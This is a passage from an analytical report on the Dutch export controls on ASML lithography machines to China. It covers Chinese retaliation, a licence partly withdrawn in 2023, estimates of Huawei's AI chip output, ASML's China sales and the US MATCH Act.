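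His remaining objection was that chips for purely military uses generally relied on technology 10 to 15 years old, and that suppliers could still sell China the machines to make them. Koekkoek made much the same argument in the Tweede Kamer later that month, but the controls were mainly aimed at future weapons.

The cost to Dutch companies also depends on how much of their Chinese business the controls covered. CNAS's *Export Controls Give ASML and the Netherlands an Opportunity to Lead* (2022) argued that ASML and ASMI, a Dutch maker of deposition equipment, could keep most of their Chinese sales even if the Netherlands adopted the American rules. The Diplomat (2023) reported ASMI's estimate that the American rules affected 40 per cent of its sales in China, which made up 16 per cent of its revenue. The affected sales were therefore about 6 per cent of total revenue, a noticeable loss but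 consistent with the CNAS argument. ASML stated in January 2023 that its business in China was mostly in older generations of chips.

### China's protests and mineral controls

Xi Jinping raised the issue with Rutte in November 2022, telling him that "we must oppose the politicisation of economic and trade issues". After the March letter, the Chinese ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, warned the Dutch cabinet in the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. When the June order appeared, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and coercing other countries into restricting exports to China.

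The Tweede Kamer's trade committee asked Schreinemacher to respond to the ambassador's remarks. In her letter of 21 April, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) wrote that his words were his own responsibility, but that the cabinet valued respectful communication between countries and was raising its concerns in this case too. Most of the short letter was conciliatory. She noted that trade between the two countries had been worth €73 billion in 2021, and said that the Netherlands was discussing the measures with China and would keep explaining its reasons.

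The Chinese accusation of coercion has some basis, since American officials pressed the Dutch government for years. But it leaves out the possibility that Dutch ministers were also persuaded. Schreinemacher called the American worries justified while still publicly refusing the American terms, when she had little reason to overstate her agreement.

On 3 July 2023, three days after the June order appeared, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Both metals are used in chipmaking, and China dominates their production. The timing, the choice of materials and the ambassador's earlier warning suggest retaliation. But the Chinese government cited national security and named no target country. Three days is also little time to prepare technical export rules, so officials had probably started work before the Dutch order came out. Chinese officials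 had other grievances, including the American rules of October 2022 and the Japanese ones that were about to take effect.

China was plausibly responding to the three countries' controls as a group, but there is little evidence that the Netherlands was the main target. Like the Dutch measure, the Chinese one required licences on security grounds for every destination. If the Chinese rules were aimed at particular countries despite their neutral wording, the Dutch rules may have been too.

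### The licence withdrawn in late 2023

On 1 January 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had "recently" withdrawn part of a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines in 2023. The withdrawal affected a small number of customers in China. DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* puts the price of the machines at €80 million to €90 million each and cites a Bloomberg report that the government had acted under American pressure.

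The exact date of the partial withdrawal is not public. The licence requirement began on 1 September 2023, so the government must have granted the licence and partly withdrawn it within the last four months of the year. ASML's word "recently" suggests December. Van Leeuwen took over from Schreinemacher on 4 December, so the decision may well have been his, but neither ASML nor the government said which minister made it.

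Sterling (2024) reported in *ASML shares dip after Netherlands revokes licence for some China exports* that a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the ministry reviewed licence requests case by case. China's foreign ministry protested and called on the Netherlands to respect the law and the stability of the two countries' markets.

MPs then asked Van Leeuwen whether the Americans had requested the withdrawal and whether they had promised anything in return. In his answers of 5 February (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk*, 2024), he refused to discuss individual licences or the content of talks with allies. He said that a risk assessment could lead officials to revise an earlier decision, and that the Netherlands had introduced the licence requirement independently. He also said that the government had granted a few licences for exports to China since September.

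His silence about an American request proves little, because Schreinemacher had given the same kind of answer about Graves in 2022. The short interval is better evidence, because officials had assessed the machines, the customers and the destination only a few months earlier, and Van Leeuwen did not say what had changed. New intelligence about a customer could explain the reversal, and Article 5 of the June order would have allowed it. But the only specific explanation made public was the reported American pressure. If that report is right, the Dutch government made a decision that Washington disliked and then partly reversed it.

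Sterling also reported that Chinese customers had been advised not to expect licences for these models from 1 January 2024. That advice is hard to reconcile with a policy of judging every export on its own facts, unless officials had already concluded that no Chinese buyer was likely to get a licence. CSIS had warned in early 2023 that the Netherlands could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of refusal without publishing the change.

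## Whether the controls limited China's AI computing power

By the start of 2024, Chinese chipmakers could no longer count on buying ASML's newest immersion machines. Schreinemacher had based her case for the controls on weapons, but much of the later debate is about the computing power available to train and run AI models. Supporters of the controls think they slow China's production of AI chips. Many members of the US Congress share that aim but think the controls came too late and covered too little. ASML's managers warn that tighter limits push China to develop its own machines sooner.

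These views could all be partly right, because a control can hold back production for some years and also give the buyer a reason to replace the supplier.

### From a lithography machine to an AI chip

ASML's product page for the NXT:1980Di gives its speed as 275 wafers an hour. A layer that needs four exposures takes four times as much machine time as a layer that needs one. Chinese chipmakers rely on multiple patterning because they cannot buy EUV machines, so each of their machines can support fewer finished wafers. Multiple patterning also lowers the yield, especially for AI chips, which are much larger than phone chips. Fewer of them fit on a wafer, and each one is more likely to contain a defect.

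The basic sum is:

working chips a month = wafers a month × chips per wafer × yield

Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI chip that joins two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package, can serve as an illustration. Tom's Hardware reported in 2024 that a die of the related 910B, made by SMIC, measures about 666 square millimetres. About 80 dies of that size fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. The Financial Times put Huawei's yield at close to 40 per cent in February 2025. A month later Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 7 nm wafers a month by the end of the year, and that about three quarters of 910Cs survived packaging. Phone chips compete for the same wafers, so suppose that Huawei's AI chips get a tenth of them:

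5,000 × 80 × 0.40 = 160,000 working dies a month

160,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 60,000 finished chips a month

That would be 720,000 chips a year. It is not an estimate of real output, because the one-tenth share is an assumption and 50,000 wafers was a target. At a yield of 20 per cent, the Financial Times figure for a year earlier, the same wafers would give only 360,000 chips. A machine with worse overlay can therefore greatly reduce a chipmaker's output of AI chips by lowering yield, even if the factory processes as many wafers as before.

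Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of DRAM that sits next to the processor. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. This would limit Huawei to about a third of the output in the example once it had used up its stock of foreign memory. Huawei announced the same month that its next chips would use memory of its own design, so CXMT may not be the only supplier. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and that rule probably matters more for the memory supply than the Dutch one.

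China also gets AI compute without making any chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, earned $2.4 billion in its last quarter from selling less advanced ones to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers bring in computers with Nvidia chips. Chinese AI companies also remotely use advanced chips in data centres abroad. Dutch export licences don't affect these sources, so China's production of AI chips is a better measure of whether Schreinemacher's controls worked than its total AI compute.

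### ASML's sales to China

ASML sold far more machines to China after the March letter than before it. The shares below come from the company's quarterly results, and the values are those shares multiplied by its total machine sales.

| Quarter | China's share of machine sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% | €0.4 billion |
| April–June 2023 | 24% | €1.4 billion |
| July–September 2023 | 46% | €2.4 billion |
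| October–December 2023 | 39% | €2.2 billion |
| January–March 2024 | 49% | €1.9 billion |
| April–June 2024 | 49% | €2.3 billion |
| July–September 2024 | 47% | €2.8 billion |
| October–December 2024 | 27% | €1.9 billion |

This looks like a rush to buy before the licences ran out. Schreinemacher announced the controls almost six months before they took effect, and ASML could still ship some of the controlled machines to China until the end of 2023 under licences it had received.

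ASML gave a different explanation. It said it had filled fewer than half of its Chinese orders in the previous two years and could now catch up because customers elsewhere had postponed deliveries. It also said most of the machines were for older kinds of chips.

Both explanations are plausible. A rush for the newest machines cannot explain why sales stayed high in 2024, when Chinese customers could hardly get them any more. But those customers had good reason to expect further controls and may have bought older models while they could. The quarterly figures do not list models or destination factories, so they do not establish how much of this equipment could help make AI chips. They do show that ASML's business in China did not shrink in the first year of the June order.

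China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, partly because AI has increased demand everywhere else. It was nearly a third in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), and the company expects around 20 per cent for 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML's total sales reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a fifth of that is about €2.3 billion. ASML may therefore still be earning roughly as much from China as in the rush of 2023, even though China's share is much smaller.

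### What SMIC and Huawei managed to make

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced Chinese processor, at the end of August 2023. TechInsights took one apart and concluded that SMIC had made the chip with its second-generation 7 nm process, known as N+2. The phone went on sale before the June order took effect, and SMIC had made the chip with machines it already owned. The chip therefore cannot be evidence against that order, although critics took it as proof that the controls had failed. It does support the criticism that the controls came too late to keep China from 7 nm.

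SMIC's progress after that was slow. In 2025 TechInsights found that the processor in a new Huawei laptop still used the N+2 process. That December it identified a newer process, N+3, in a Huawei phone, but judged it clearly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC had started making 5 nm chips in volume in 2020.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. His figure may be too low, since he was defending the controls and a low number helped his case. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025, though the company may make fewer than it planned.

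Even these numbers do not measure what Chinese factories can make, because many of the Ascend chips that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 may contain silicon from Taiwan. Allen wrote that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries, despite American rules meant to prevent it. That is enough for about a million 910Cs before packaging losses. Crediting all the chips to SMIC would therefore overstate how well China coped with the equipment controls.

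Comparing computing power also requires accounting for the speed of each chip. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that Huawei's chips would add up to about 5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. His assumptions about production were generous to Huawei. McGuire supports the controls, and his figure for 2026 is a forecast, but the gap is so large that Huawei could make several times as many chips as he assumed and still be far behind.

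### How much of this is due to the June order

Most of the shortage of Chinese AI chips probably has causes other than the 2023 Dutch controls. The Dutch government has refused export licences for EUV machines since 2019, and American rules from 2020 prevent Huawei from openly ordering chips from TSMC. The American rules of October 2022 and Japan's controls also restrict many tools that the Dutch list leaves out.

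The June order added a narrower limit by keeping most Chinese factories from getting more machines of the NXT:2000i type and later. In the example above, suppose that the better overlay of these machines would have raised SMIC's yield from 40 to 50 per cent. The order would then have reduced Huawei's possible output by a fifth. No public study measures the real difference, and SMIC could offset some of it by using its best machines only for the most critical layers.

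The order is also less likely to explain the results of 2023 and 2024 because a chipmaker needs months to install a new machine and get it into production. The effect should grow as Chinese companies try to add factories and move beyond 7 nm. A modest but increasing delay is therefore more plausible than either a great success or a failure.

### The gaps and the later amendments

An export licence requirement does not apply to machines already in China, but those machines need spare parts, software updates and repairs, often from ASML's engineers. The June order covers part of this support through its entries for software and technology, because EU export law defines the "use" of a machine to include installation, maintenance and repair. But the order has no separate entry for ordinary spare parts, and the minister can license servicing even for machines whose export would now be refused.

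Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Dutch government planned not to renew some of ASML's servicing licences for China when they expired at the end of the year. The government does not discuss individual licences, so it is hard to tell how strict it has been. Withholding servicing is probably its strongest remaining means of restricting China's chip production, because refusing to repair old machines can reduce a factory's existing output, while refusing to sell new ones limits growth.

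In September 2024 Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, extended the licence requirement to the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines. This returned decisions about sales to advanced Chinese factories from the American government to the Dutch government. The Dutch rule also covers sales to factories that make older chips, which the American rule of October 2023 did not cover.

From April 2025, ASML and other companies also needed a licence to export certain measuring and inspection equipment. Chipmakers use this equipment to raise their yield by finding misaligned layers and other defects. It matters most to chipmakers that depend on multiple patterning.

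The Netherlands changed its rules again in November 2025, the same month an updated EU common list took effect. The new list added several kinds of chipmaking equipment that only individual member states had controlled before, and the Dutch change was probably made mostly to match it. Equipment on the common list is controlled in every member state, not just in those with their own national lists.

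Each of these steps came after Chinese companies had had time to buy. The NXT:1980i remained free of Dutch controls for a year after the June order took effect, and during that time China accounted for close to half of ASML's machine sales. Critics who call the original controls too narrow have a good argument, and the Dutch government in effect accepted it by adding the machine to the controls.

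### China's own lithography machines

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that new American restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, but a Chinese factory that cannot buy from ASML does have more reason to try a worse Chinese machine and help its maker improve it.

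The lithography machines that China had announced by the end of 2025 were far behind ASML's. In September 2024 China's industry ministry promoted a DUV machine with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay of 8 nanometres, compared with 38 and 1.6 nanometres for ASML's NXT:1980Di, which dates from 2015. A year later the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from a Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, that was designed for 28 nm chips. With multiple patterning it might eventually make 7 nm chips, but even if the test succeeded, reliable production would still be a long way off.

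Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

China would probably have pursued these efforts even if Schreinemacher had not issued the June order. It was funding its own lithography industry long before 2023, and its government had already seen that foreign supply could stop. The obvious motive for an EUV programme is the refusal of 2019. The June order may have added urgency to the work on immersion machines in particular.

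### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, which would go much further than the Dutch controls. Pete Ricketts sponsored the Senate version, together with Andy Kim, James Risch and Chuck Schumer.

As introduced, the bill would ban sales of the most essential equipment to anyone in China. Senator Kim says this would include, at a minimum, immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools, which carve a wafer at very low temperatures. The bill would also write restrictions on five Chinese chip companies, including SMIC and CXMT, into law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to foreign machines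 that use American software, technology or components.

The countrywide ban builds on the American rule of October 2023, which concerned only advanced factories. The ban would also stop sales to factories that make chips for cars and household appliances. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the new restrictions, unlike the 2023 rule, would be in a statute, so a future president could not lift them alone.

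Senator Ricketts (2026) argues that the present rules are weak because Chinese companies can get around them through subsidiaries and front companies, and because allies still supply tools and servicing that American companies may not. Other sponsors connect the bill directly to AI. In Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Bill Huizenga, who chairs the House subcommittee on export controls, accuses China of using American and allied equipment to modernise its military and "pursue global AI dominance". The aim Schreinemacher gave for the Dutch controls in 2023 was much narrower.

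The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls DUV machines the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain, and thinks ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The reasoning is sound because the machines need constant maintenance, but the timescale is less certain, since it depends on how many spare parts Chinese companies have stored and how much of the maintenance they can learn to do themselves.

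The Dutch government opposes the bill. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the current foreign trade minister, went to Washington in June to lobby against it. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described him as mainly irritated after the talks. Quell reported that on 26 November he told the Tweede Kamer that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. A week earlier, a foreign ministry spokesperson had objected to the bill's reach beyond American borders and called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

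Sjoerdsma's position resembles the one Schreinemacher took on *Buitenhof* in January 2023, when she refused to simply accept the proposed controls. But she was negotiating over machines her government was willing to control. A ban on immersion machines for all of China would leave no room for case-by-case decisions, and a Dutch law that copied it could hardly be country-neutral.

The cost would also be higher. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

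Congress has already softened the bill. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes that a revised version dropped the China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools after equipment suppliers objected, but kept the controls on immersion DUV. According to Faisal, negotiators also replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission. If that is right, ASML could keep repairing some machines in China.

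Supporters of the MATCH Act plan to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Semafor reported in late August that the White House opposed the act and two related bills on AI chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures on 3 December. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last the plan needed and that Congress might publish the defence bill within days.

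The Dutch parliament made a late appeal to Congress in a letter arguing that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced his own direct appeal (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). On 5 December 2026 the bill was still not law, and Sjoerdsma had said that the cabinet was preparing in case it passed.
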